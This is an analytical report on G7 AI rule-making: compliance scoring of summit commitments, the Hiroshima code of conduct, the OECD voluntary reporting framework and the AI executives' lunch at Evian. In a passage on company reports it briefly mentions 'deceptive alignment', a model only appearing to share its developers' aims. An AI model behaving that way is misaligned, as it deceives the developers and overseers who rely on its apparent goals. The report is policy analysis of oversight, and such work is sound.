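# AI rule-making at the G7: how governments and AI companies set international norms, and who has no seat

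## How the G7 makes rules

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum in which the leaders of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet once a year, together with the European Union. The first such meeting, in 1975, was about the world economy. The seven countries have just under a tenth of the world's people and produce about 44% of world output at market exchange rates, or a little under 30% when adjusted for price differences. The forum has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and no court enforces the promises members make there.

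AI commitments first appeared in the G7 leaders' texts in 2018, when the summit produced 23 of them, according to Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. The 2025 summit produced a record 70 commitments on digital and quantum technology, about two thirds of them on AI. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began to write norms, including a code of conduct, for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

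### The yearly cycle

The G7 presidency passes from one member to the next each January. Canada held it in 2025, France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The European Union takes part in the G7 but does not hold the presidency. The country holding the presidency chooses the year's priorities, hosts the meetings, prepares first drafts and decides whom to invite. A partner country is a non-member invited to some of the year's meetings, so which countries are partners depends on who is hosting.

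Leaders write little of what they adopt. Each leader's personal envoy, called a sherpa, negotiates the drafts with the others in the months before the summit. Ministers for energy, industry and other fields meet separately and publish their own texts, some on the leaders' instructions. Outsiders send in recommendations through engagement groups, officially recognised bodies for business, labour, civil society and others. The business group, the Business 7, negotiates a communiqué of proposals, presents it to the leaders and presses them to adopt the proposals as commitments, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) by Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

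The members decide by consensus, without a vote, so any one of them can block a sentence or a whole document. At the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders did not issue the usual single communiqué because they could not agree on matters such as holding Russia to account for its war in Ukraine (Global News, 2025). They did agree on separate statements about AI and quantum technology, a result that the Italian institute IAI (2025) called a "digital exception". They may have agreed on AI more easily because the text required little of anyone.

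The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), the handbook of the Toronto researchers who grade G7 summits, classes the G7 as an informal, political, "soft law" institution. Members that break a promise risk embarrassment and their partners' irritation, but no formal penalty. The same is true of a voluntary code, a published set of commitments that a company or state may adopt and that no court enforces. A technical standard is a more exact, detailed specification, usually written by a standards body, that people can use to check a product or process. The G7 can call for standards but does not write them.

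### One AI commitment from start to finish

At Kananaskis, the leaders adopted the G7 (2025) *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity*. They promised faster adoption of AI in government, help for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), work on the energy needs of data centres, and partnerships with developing countries. The promise to SMEs is the best documented of the four.

Work on it began before the summit. In May 2025 the provincial government of Newfoundland and Labrador held a workshop on AI and small business with a local development association and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states that often does staff work for the G7. At the presidency's request, OECD staff also wrote a discussion paper, *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, with evidence on how far small firms lag behind large ones in adopting AI.

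In June the leaders committed to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs for SMEs", publish a common blueprint for such firms, deepen exchanges of skilled staff, and develop tools that build trust in AI. The annex that gives the details uses weaker wording. It says the leaders "intend" to deliver the blueprint and that governments "can choose to implement" its recommendations. The statement places no duty on frontier developers. The closest it comes is a promise to "raise awareness" of the questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the 2023 code of conduct.

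On 9 December 2025, the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal and welcomed the finished blueprint, which the Canadian presidency had developed "with input from G7 partners". In their G7 (2025) statement, they also acknowledged contributions from the OECD and Canada's three national AI institutes. Much of their own advice is phrased as things they "see value" in or that regulators "may wish" to do. A second product, the G7's *Toolkit for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises (SMEs) Deploying Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, drew on an online workshop in July and a follow-up survey.

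The G7 Research Group found two explicit AI mandates from leaders to ministers in the Kananaskis texts, one on the public sector and one on energy. The energy mandate was due by the end of 2025, and the ministers met it on 31 October with their G7 (2025) *Energy and AI Work Plan*. Like the leaders' text, the plan is a list of intentions, but a longer one, covering power supply, grids, skills and the security of data centres. On measuring AI models' energy use, the ministers undertook to identify voluntary initiatives "where appropriate".

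Canada handed the G7 presidency to France in January 2026, and France was free to choose other priorities. Habit provides some continuity. The 2025 work on small firms, for example, built on a report from Italy's presidency the year before. But the emphasis shifts from one presidency to the next. Bitter (2026) calculated in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that digital matters made up 47% of all commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at the summit in Evian, France, in June 2026.

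### What "having a seat" can mean

Having a seat at the G7 can mean drafting, deciding, being consulted or being present. In practice, a country or group may have one of these roles without the others, and the Kananaskis work includes examples of most of them.

Whoever drafts a text has the power to choose the words that everyone else must then argue about. The presidency has most of this power, as Canada did with the blueprint. People who represent no government also have some, such as the OECD staff who prepared the discussion paper. They could frame the problem and propose categories, but they could not approve or block the result.

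Only the G7 members and the European Union have a say in decisions, because only they can withhold consent. Access to the meetings, however extensive, does not give anyone else that power.

Decision-makers who consult a group hear its views before deciding but have no obligation to act on them. It is hard to establish afterwards how much the consultation influenced the decision. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025) sets sentences from the summit texts beside similar Business 7 proposals. One pair matches the leaders' support for trustworthy cross-border data flows with a business recommendation on the same subject. However, the leaders "reiterate" a position they already held, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the recommendation influenced the text.

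Being present is the loosest of the four. Kirton counts only two summits in the G7's history at which leaders held a formal session with private-sector representatives: Deauville in 2011, with internet executives, and Evian in 2026, with the heads of AI companies. The influence that comes with being present depends on who attends and what is still open to negotiation. An executive whose company controls a model that governments want has something to bargain with even without a vote. A partner country that arrives when the text is complete can only endorse it or decline. A single sentence at the end of the energy work plan records that Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but does not show whether they influenced the rest of the text.

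### Do members keep their promises?

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has graded G7 members' performance every year since 1996. Volunteers write its compliance reports without direct funding. On the eve of the leaders' session with AI executives at Evian, Kirton used the grades to argue that the G7 is "a proven performer" on AI. Members' compliance with their AI and quantum commitments was 74% overall and 76% for the United States. Compliance with the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis averaged 91%, with the United States at 84%.

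The 74% covers digitalisation and quantum technology as well as AI. Scott explains that it is based on 22 assessed commitments, with yearly scores going back to 2000. It is slightly below the G7's average of 78% on all subjects, and members' scores range from 90% for the United Kingdom to 51% for Italy. The figure is best treated as approximate, because it is hard to reconcile with the yearly scores that Scott gives beside it. The lowest is 72%, for 2019, while those for 2000, 2023 and 2024 are all 94% or more, which would put the average of the 22 commitments above 75% however the years are weighted.

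Analysts make a score in several steps. They first select some of the summit's commitments, 20 out of 148 in the case of Kananaskis. For each one they define the key terms and write rules for what will count. They then search public sources for what each member did between that summit and the next, and give it +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the promise. Finally they average the marks and convert them:

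percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

A member that only partly kept a promise therefore scores 50%, and only outright failure scores zero. On the original scale, 74% is +0.48, roughly halfway between partial and full compliance.

The 91% is the average across six commitments. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) lists them with each member's marks.

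| Kananaskis commitment | Leaders' text | Score | Members with only partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close digital divides with developing countries | AI | 94% | Germany |
| Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms | AI | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | AI | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |
| Promote investment in quantum research and commercialisation | Quantum | 100% | None |
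| Promote quantum-resilient data security | Quantum | 88% | France, Japan |
| Develop skills for quantum jobs | Quantum | 88% | Italy, United States |

Only half of these come from the AI statement, and none concerns the testing of frontier models or the conduct of the companies that build them. Scott's figures imply about 47 AI commitments at Kananaskis, so the analysts graded a small sample, which was not chosen at random. Under the Global Governance Program's manual, a commitment's importance is the first criterion, but selectors may also prefer commitments that members can act on within a year and that are easy to find information about.

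When a G7 promise is vague, the analysts who grade compliance have to decide for themselves what it requires. At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders promised to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave full marks for four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change work or setting up retraining programmes, and partial marks for one to three. Every member except France got full marks, for an average of 94%. The grading did not require any data on whether women, migrants or rural workers had better chances of getting a job.

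The actions counted towards a commitment can also be only loosely related to it. One of the six Kananaskis commitments in the table concerns skills for the quantum sector. To justify Canada's full mark, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen first cite a grant of CAD 656,053 to a project on workplaces for women with episodic disabilities. The grant is one item in a longer list, but it has no stated connection with quantum technology.

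Under the manual, a government should make a conscious new or altered effort to meet a commitment, but the commitment need not strictly have caused that effort, and a government that fulfils it by chance may still count as compliant. Funding announced shortly before the summit can qualify if most of the money is paid out afterwards. A promise to "sustain" investment makes it even harder to separate the summit's influence from what governments were doing anyway. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists what members are doing for small firms. The British entry opens with a plan from January 2025, five months before Kananaskis, and the German one includes more than €3.5 billion invested since 2018.

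The compliance reports are still useful as a record of whether governments did something in the promised direction, and few other bodies try to keep one. Analysts who find no evidence of action must give −1, and low marks do occur. The Kananaskis promise to develop a roadmap for standards-based markets in critical minerals, which named a specific product, scored 31%. Scores also change with events. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026), which covered the period to December, gave the commitment on AI for small firms 75%. By June the score had risen to 88%, after France and Germany moved from partial to full marks.

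The Global Governance Program's manual distinguishes "first-order compliance", what governments do to carry out a promise, from whether those actions then help or harm the outcome the leaders wanted. The published percentages measure only first-order compliance. The manual's formula for estimating potential impact multiplies a member's score by the size of its economy. This gives American action more weight than Canadian action, but it doesn't measure whether a small firm in either country uses AI any better than before.

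## The Hiroshima code of conduct and company reporting

The G7's main AI instrument is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme on advanced AI that the leaders began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It consists of guiding principles, a code of conduct that turns them into eleven actions, and a questionnaire, open since February 2025, in which organisations describe how they carry out those actions. The instrument applies to companies, so the Toronto compliance scores, which cover governments, do not measure compliance with it.

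### How the G7 drafted the code

ChatGPT had been public for about six months when the leaders met in Hiroshima. They asked their ministers to work on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. On 7 September 2023 the digital ministers agreed to write a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders published the finished code on 30 October, together with eleven guiding principles under the same headings.

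People outside the seven governments had only a small part of that time to comment. JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese digital policy foundation, wrote that October that the government planned to take account of views from outside the G7 and then report to the leaders. These would include views heard at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting for governments, companies and civil society. Japan hosted the forum in Kyoto that month, and it ended on 12 October, 18 days before the code came out. *What Is the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework?* (Ema, 2025) also lists a high-level multi-stakeholder meeting in Kyoto in October. The European Commission also ran a survey on the draft principles, but for only about a week.

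In the G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, the leaders told ministers to hold a much wider consultation with governments, academics, civil society and companies, "not only those in the G7 but also in the economies beyond". The eleven actions were already final by then, but the consultation could still affect the larger policy framework that ministers completed in December. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* explains that this framework combined the code with an OECD report on generative AI, principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and joint projects.

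### The match with the White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The table lists shortened versions of these commitments and the G7's eleven actions side by side.

| G7 code, October 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment | Test models, internally and with outsiders, for misuse, societal and national security risks | Close |
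| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Partial |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Very close |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Share information on risks with companies and governments | Close |
| 5. Adopt and disclose governance and risk management policies | None | None |
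| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Close |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example by watermarking | The same, for audio and visual content | Close |
| 8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks | Prioritise research on societal risks | Close |
| 9. Prioritise AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps address society's greatest challenges | Close |
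| 10. Advance and adopt international technical standards | No separate commitment, but a mention of shared standards under information sharing | Partial |
| 11. Control data inputs and protect personal data and intellectual property | None, apart from research on privacy and security for the companies' own unreleased models | None |

All eight White House commitments have a counterpart in the code, and some of the wording is the same. Both texts call for public reports on a system's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", a phrase that two groups of officials are unlikely to have chosen independently.

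The G7 negotiators therefore probably worked from the White House list. In July, the White House said that the commitments complemented Japan's work on the Hiroshima process and that it had already discussed them with 20 other governments, including all the other G7 members. However, American officials could have brought the text into the G7 without any company lobbying the other six members. Testing, watermarking and information sharing were also common proposals in 2023, so the two texts would have overlapped somewhat in any case.

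The companies had a clearer influence on the July list. No law obliged them to accept anything, so the list could contain only what they were willing to promise. When the G7 adopted the list's contents, it asked the largest American developers for little beyond what they had agreed to three months earlier.

The additions are evidence on the other side. Writers and artists were already suing AI developers over training data in 2023, but the July commitments mentioned intellectual property only to protect the companies' own unreleased models. The G7 governments included other people's intellectual property in the code, though they asked only for "appropriate" measures. Going further would require drafts or minutes showing who proposed each line, and the G7 does not publish them.

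There is direct evidence that companies helped with the questionnaire. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page describes the organisation as "informed by leading AI developers" when it helped the G7 design the questionnaire.

### How the reporting framework works

At first the G7 had no way to find out whether anyone followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, digital ministers promised to develop one. They then asked the OECD to propose a mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

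The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them reported in April, and Amazon followed in October.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside study of the framework. It is a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. The study describes the framework's first version, which has 39 questions in seven sections: risk identification, risk management and security, public documentation, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Some questions are quite specific, such as whether the organisation has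 a programme to detect insider threats and how it protects model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it.

Reporting is open to far more organisations than the frontier developers. The OECD defines advanced AI as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which covers most machine learning. It requires an organisation's home country to belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD), or to adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues point out that the conditions may also exclude companies from 13 countries whose governments have declared support for the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

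Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that they are, to the best of its knowledge.

Organisations that report and commit to the code appear under the "HAIP Brand", a web page with their names and logos. The heaviest penalty available is removal from this page, which the OECD can impose on an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report or fails to file a new report within 12 months. OECD staff do not check the substance of the reports, so someone else would normally have to discover false information first.

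### Two companies, one question

The first question in the 2025 version was how the organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers with a single sentence directing the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company scores models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, it must have them before it develops the model further. OpenAI also classifies risks of all kinds as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable, and lists eight areas to which it pays particular attention, including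 cyber attacks, privacy and bias.

OpenAI's answer is the more useful of the two to someone who reads only the report, but it does not give the test results that would put a model at "High" or name a model that has reached that level. A reader learns what the categories are but cannot check whether the company applies them correctly. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, but its answer does not give the thresholds either.

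More than 30 of the 39 answers in Anthropic's April 2025 report do little except send the reader to other pages. A link can lead to better information than a summary would give, and Anthropic's website has a good deal of it, but a company can change the page after filing its report. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for example, now refers to SB 53, a California law on frontier developers that the governor signed five months after Anthropic reported.

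### What researchers found in the first reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 submissions. It found that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, according to a summary by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. Smaller developers concentrate on specific risks and pass on information in their contracts with clients.

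The OECD's press release, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, described "increasingly sophisticated" methods for evaluating risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The evidence for a trend is thin, because the reports consisted of the companies' own descriptions and there were no earlier reports under the framework to compare them with. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, MLex's reporter Hersey (2025) noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

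Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones. Bogen and colleagues report that the companies had various motives for taking part. When the researchers suggested ranking or scoring the reports, companies objected. Their objections are understandable, but awkward given that the framework's stated purposes include comparability.

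Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on particular models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as users. A business customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

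A report's length is a poor guide to its content. According to the appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study, Microsoft's report was 60 pages long, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Most answers were general. Companies confirmed, for example, that they had privacy policies, but wrote little about how they removed personal details from training data. They often didn't distinguish current practices from plans and trials. They described tests for dangerous behaviour but rarely gave error rates or scores. Some answers gave more detail, such as OpenAI's report that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined its GPT-4o model before release. That figure shows the scale of the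 testing, but a reader would also need to know what the testers found.

Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "does your organisation do this?" They also noticed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny, which could easily have written more, gave less detail and relied on documents they had published elsewhere.

The survey is weaker evidence than the team's reading of the reports, because the team found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. About half of them knew of the framework but not in detail, and the proportion among all AI professionals may well be lower. The study also has links to the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The team disclosed both links, and its findings on the reports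 are unflattering to those companies.

### What version 2.0 changed

In December 2025 the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help people understand the reports (G7, 2025). On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris, aiming in particular to attract smaller firms (OECD, 2026). It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries.

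The new form keeps the same seven sections but replaces free text with a mixture of tick-boxes and written answers, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains in its guide for companies. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and the form then marks the questions recommended for each role. This deals with one of the main complaints about the first version.

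OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* includes a question about how organisations classify risks. An organisation can tick boxes to say that it keeps an internal list of risk categories, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, follows an external framework or consults outsiders. It must then explain in writing how it decides when a severe risk is "unreasonable", or describe its decision process if it has no formal thresholds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 answers would look much more alike on this form, at least in the tick-boxes. Readers would have to look for the thresholds themselves in the written answers, because a tick shows only that a company claims to have them.

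The more searching of the new questions cover who has the authority to release a model, what evidence that person needs and who must approve the decision. Organisations also state whether a national AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took part in their testing. Other questions cover agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and the risks when several such systems interact.

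The copyright section is less convincing. Companies can tick "safeguards" that include a "transformative data preparation process" and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. These terms closely resemble the arguments AI developers use to defend themselves in American copyright cases, so a company that ticks them has stated its legal position but has not necessarily taken a precaution.

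Under version 2.0, the OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports show which parts an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what they found. An organisation can now tick "independent third-party red teaming", meaning that outsiders attacked its system to look for weaknesses, but the OECD does not confirm that they did.

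The change of format also creates a problem for research. Some questions differ from those in 2025, and many answers now take a different form, so it will be hard to tell whether a company that looks more careful in 2026 has changed its practices or only looks that way because the questionnaire improved.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. On 2 October 2026 it published 31 reports under version 2.0, and by 19 November it had added four more. The OECD's table of submissions lists each organisation's country.

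| Country | First 19 reports, April 2025 | 31 reports, 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 3 (Israel, Romania, South Korea) | 4 (India, Luxembourg, Romania, South Korea) |

French organisations account for most of the growth. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris at an event organised by Tech7, a G7 engagement group for technology companies. Japan, which started the process, was equally well represented in the first round. Companies seem to join when their own government is promoting the framework. Italy is an exception, since it held the presidency while the OECD was developing the framework, but no Italian organisation has ever submitted a report. Only two of the 31 reports came from countries outside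 the G7 and the European Union.

Seven Japanese organisations reported each time, but two of the seven changed. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) names the original group. Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten reported again in October 2026. SoftBank and Preferred Networks did not, and the other two reports came from Hitachi and the health technology company Ubie.

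Many of the reporting organizations are far from the frontier of AI. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The next table covers nine companies that develop large general-purpose models, as of 19 November 2026.

| Developer | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Google | April 2025 | October 2026, it appears |
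| Microsoft | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 |
| Amazon | October 2025 | None, though it had pledged one |
| Cohere (Canada) | None | October 2026 |
| Mistral AI (France) | None | None, though it had pledged one |
| Meta | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

Most of the best-known frontier developers have reported twice, which is a good result for a voluntary scheme. Meta has not reported, even though it had accepted the very similar White House commitments. No Chinese developer has reported.

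Pledges matched actual reporting less closely in 2026 than in 2025. More than 50 organisations promised in May 2026 to use the new version, according to the OECD, but fewer than half of them had a report in the table by 19 November. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but reported. Of the 25 organisations that had used the first version, 16 had filed again by then. The other nine still had their last reports in the table, although these were past the 12-month limit.

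### Criticism and defence

Critics' main objection is that companies report on themselves and nobody evaluates the reports. *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that an organisation can complete the questionnaire in full even if its answers are wrong. The article proposes that governments make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

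Making reporting compulsory would also address the problem of companies that don't take part. Meta and xAI have suffered no visible loss by staying out. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half reported in the first round. They recommend a milder remedy than a legal duty, in which governments and large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts.

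The first argument for the framework is that it would make companies' practices easier to compare. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), from the body that represents companies at the OECD, lists comparability and the spread of good practice among the scheme's aims. Even sympathetic researchers found that the first round largely failed to make companies comparable. Version 2.0 should make it easier to compare whether companies have a given policy, though probably not whether the policy works.

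Taking part also costs little, which has brought in organisations that a stricter scheme would have put off. Three of the first 24 reporters had fewer than ten employees. An audit might cost such a firm more than the publicity was worth, and it could leave. This argument is much weaker for OpenAI or Google, which could afford an audit and whose models carry far greater risks. The G7 could ask more of the largest developers than of a school, but version 2.0 sorts organisations by role and makes the question about size optional.

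Some of the benefit may come from filling in the form. Participants told researchers that doing so helped them find gaps in their procedures, settle who was responsible for what and bring scattered policies together. That is plausible, especially for companies new to the subject. But these accounts come from organisations that chose to take part, and no one has compared their conduct with that of similar companies that did not.

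Finally, defenders see the voluntary code as a base for later law, and Japan is the best example. Kiuchi (2025), the minister responsible, explained in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* that under the country's AI Act of 2025 the government issues guidelines in line with international norms, and businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. A government panel had earlier recommended that the guidelines follow the Hiroshima process. Yet the act does not fine companies that ignore the guidelines, so the code now has a place in Japanese law but is not enforceable there.

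Law has also influenced the voluntary reports. Hersey noted that companies emphasised European Union legislation as a source of their AI governance. For those companies, the report may be mainly a summary of work they were doing to satisfy a regulator. Such a report would take little extra work and be reasonably credible where the regulator checks, but the G7 code would deserve less of the credit for the work it describes. Under the 2026 action plan of the countries that support the process, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Singapore's media and communications regulator and Fayston Preparatory School are to analyse how the reporting framework fits with national ones.

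## AI chief executives at the Evian summit

Companies file their Hiroshima reports with the OECD, and G7 leaders are not required to read them. On 17 June 2026, the last day of the Evian summit, the heads of leading AI companies spoke to the leaders in person over a working lunch. The timing was awkward because five days earlier the US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two most advanced models, and the company had taken both offline for everyone.

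### The lunch and its guest list

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the lunch. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) that it began at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes. POLITICO reported in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that it lasted more than two hours, but the ministry's figure looks more careful.

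All seven G7 leaders attended, as did the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that President Trump brought his secretaries of state, treasury and commerce. Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that all the "G7+" leaders also took part, by which he meant the leaders of the partner countries Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Separate evidence supports this for two of the five. India published Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and press photographs show President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea at the table.

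The Japanese ministry lists twelve companies. The table adds the representatives named in press reports.

| Home country | Company | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Dario Amodei |
| United States | Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis |
| United States | OpenAI | Sam Altman |
| United States | Meta | Alexandr Wang |
| United States | Salesforce | Marc Benioff |
| Canada | Cohere | Aidan Gomez |
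| France | Mistral AI | Arthur Mensch |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Robin Rombach |
| Italy | Domyn | Head of the company |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Ren Ito |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia | Victor Riparbelli |
| India | Sarvam AI | Pratyush Kumar |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and the table counts it as American.

Other counts differ. POLITICO wrote of 11 chief executives, Macron of "around a dozen" technology leaders, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) of "more than a dozen AI bosses". Twelve is the best supported number, because the ministry named every company and published its list after the event. An earlier list, in a Reuters item that Euronext carried on 12 June, had eleven names. Reuters called it "non-exhaustive", and it omitted Domyn, which Newsday confirms was there. POLITICO may have taken its number from that list, or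 it may have left out Wang, who is Meta's chief AI officer and not its chief executive.

The French presidency controlled the invitations. Its office released a list of attendees, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026), and Macron invited Altman personally. Bitter describes the group as the three leading American developers, a company from every G7 member and one from India. Bitter says this shows that the other members see dependence on the United States as a liability and want their own AI industries. The inference is reasonable, although it doesn't account for Meta or Salesforce.

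Nationality clearly counted as well as technical rank. Synthesia makes AI-generated video and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and neither builds the kind of model that had alarmed governments that spring. Companies evidently didn't need a good record under the G7's own code to be included, since Meta took part and has never filed a Hiroshima report.

No company came from Africa or Latin America, although the presidents of Egypt, Kenya and Brazil were on the guest list. South Korea also had a leader there but no company. India was the only country outside the G7 with both a leader and a company there.

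### Deauville and the Business 7

The only earlier session of this kind was also hosted by France, at Deauville in 2011, when Russia was still a member and the group was called the G8. Just before the summit, President Nicolas Sarkozy gathered the internet industry in Paris for a two-day conference, the e-G8 Forum. A small delegation that included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google then took the conference's conclusions to the leaders. The leaders' declaration that year had a section on the internet, with principles on privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. More executives took part at Evian, each speaking for one company, but the leaders adopted no separate text on AI.

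The lunch also differed from the usual route for business recommendations, the Business 7's wide-ranging communiqué. The national business federations that negotiate the communiqué represent companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it, and they have to settle their differences beforehand. The guests at the lunch did not need anyone else's agreement to what they said. Kirton stresses that the Evian session was about AI alone and that its guests came from leading AI firms.

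They also left much less in writing. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce could check the 2025 summit texts for matches with Business 7 proposals. A similar check for the Evian lunch can draw only on the remarks that speakers chose to release.

Kirton, writing the day before, thought inviting executives could be useful because no G7 leader is an expert on AI. Executives could tell Trump, with more authority than his fellow leaders, that the United States needed its allies' help to keep its own networks secure and stay ahead of China. At least one guest, Mensch, seems to have made a similar argument. He told POLITICO afterwards that he had argued for keeping supply chains interdependent as a source of stability.

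### What the leaders say they said

Several governments published accounts of what their own leader told the meeting. These accounts reliably show the positions that leaders wanted to be seen taking, but they leave out the replies.

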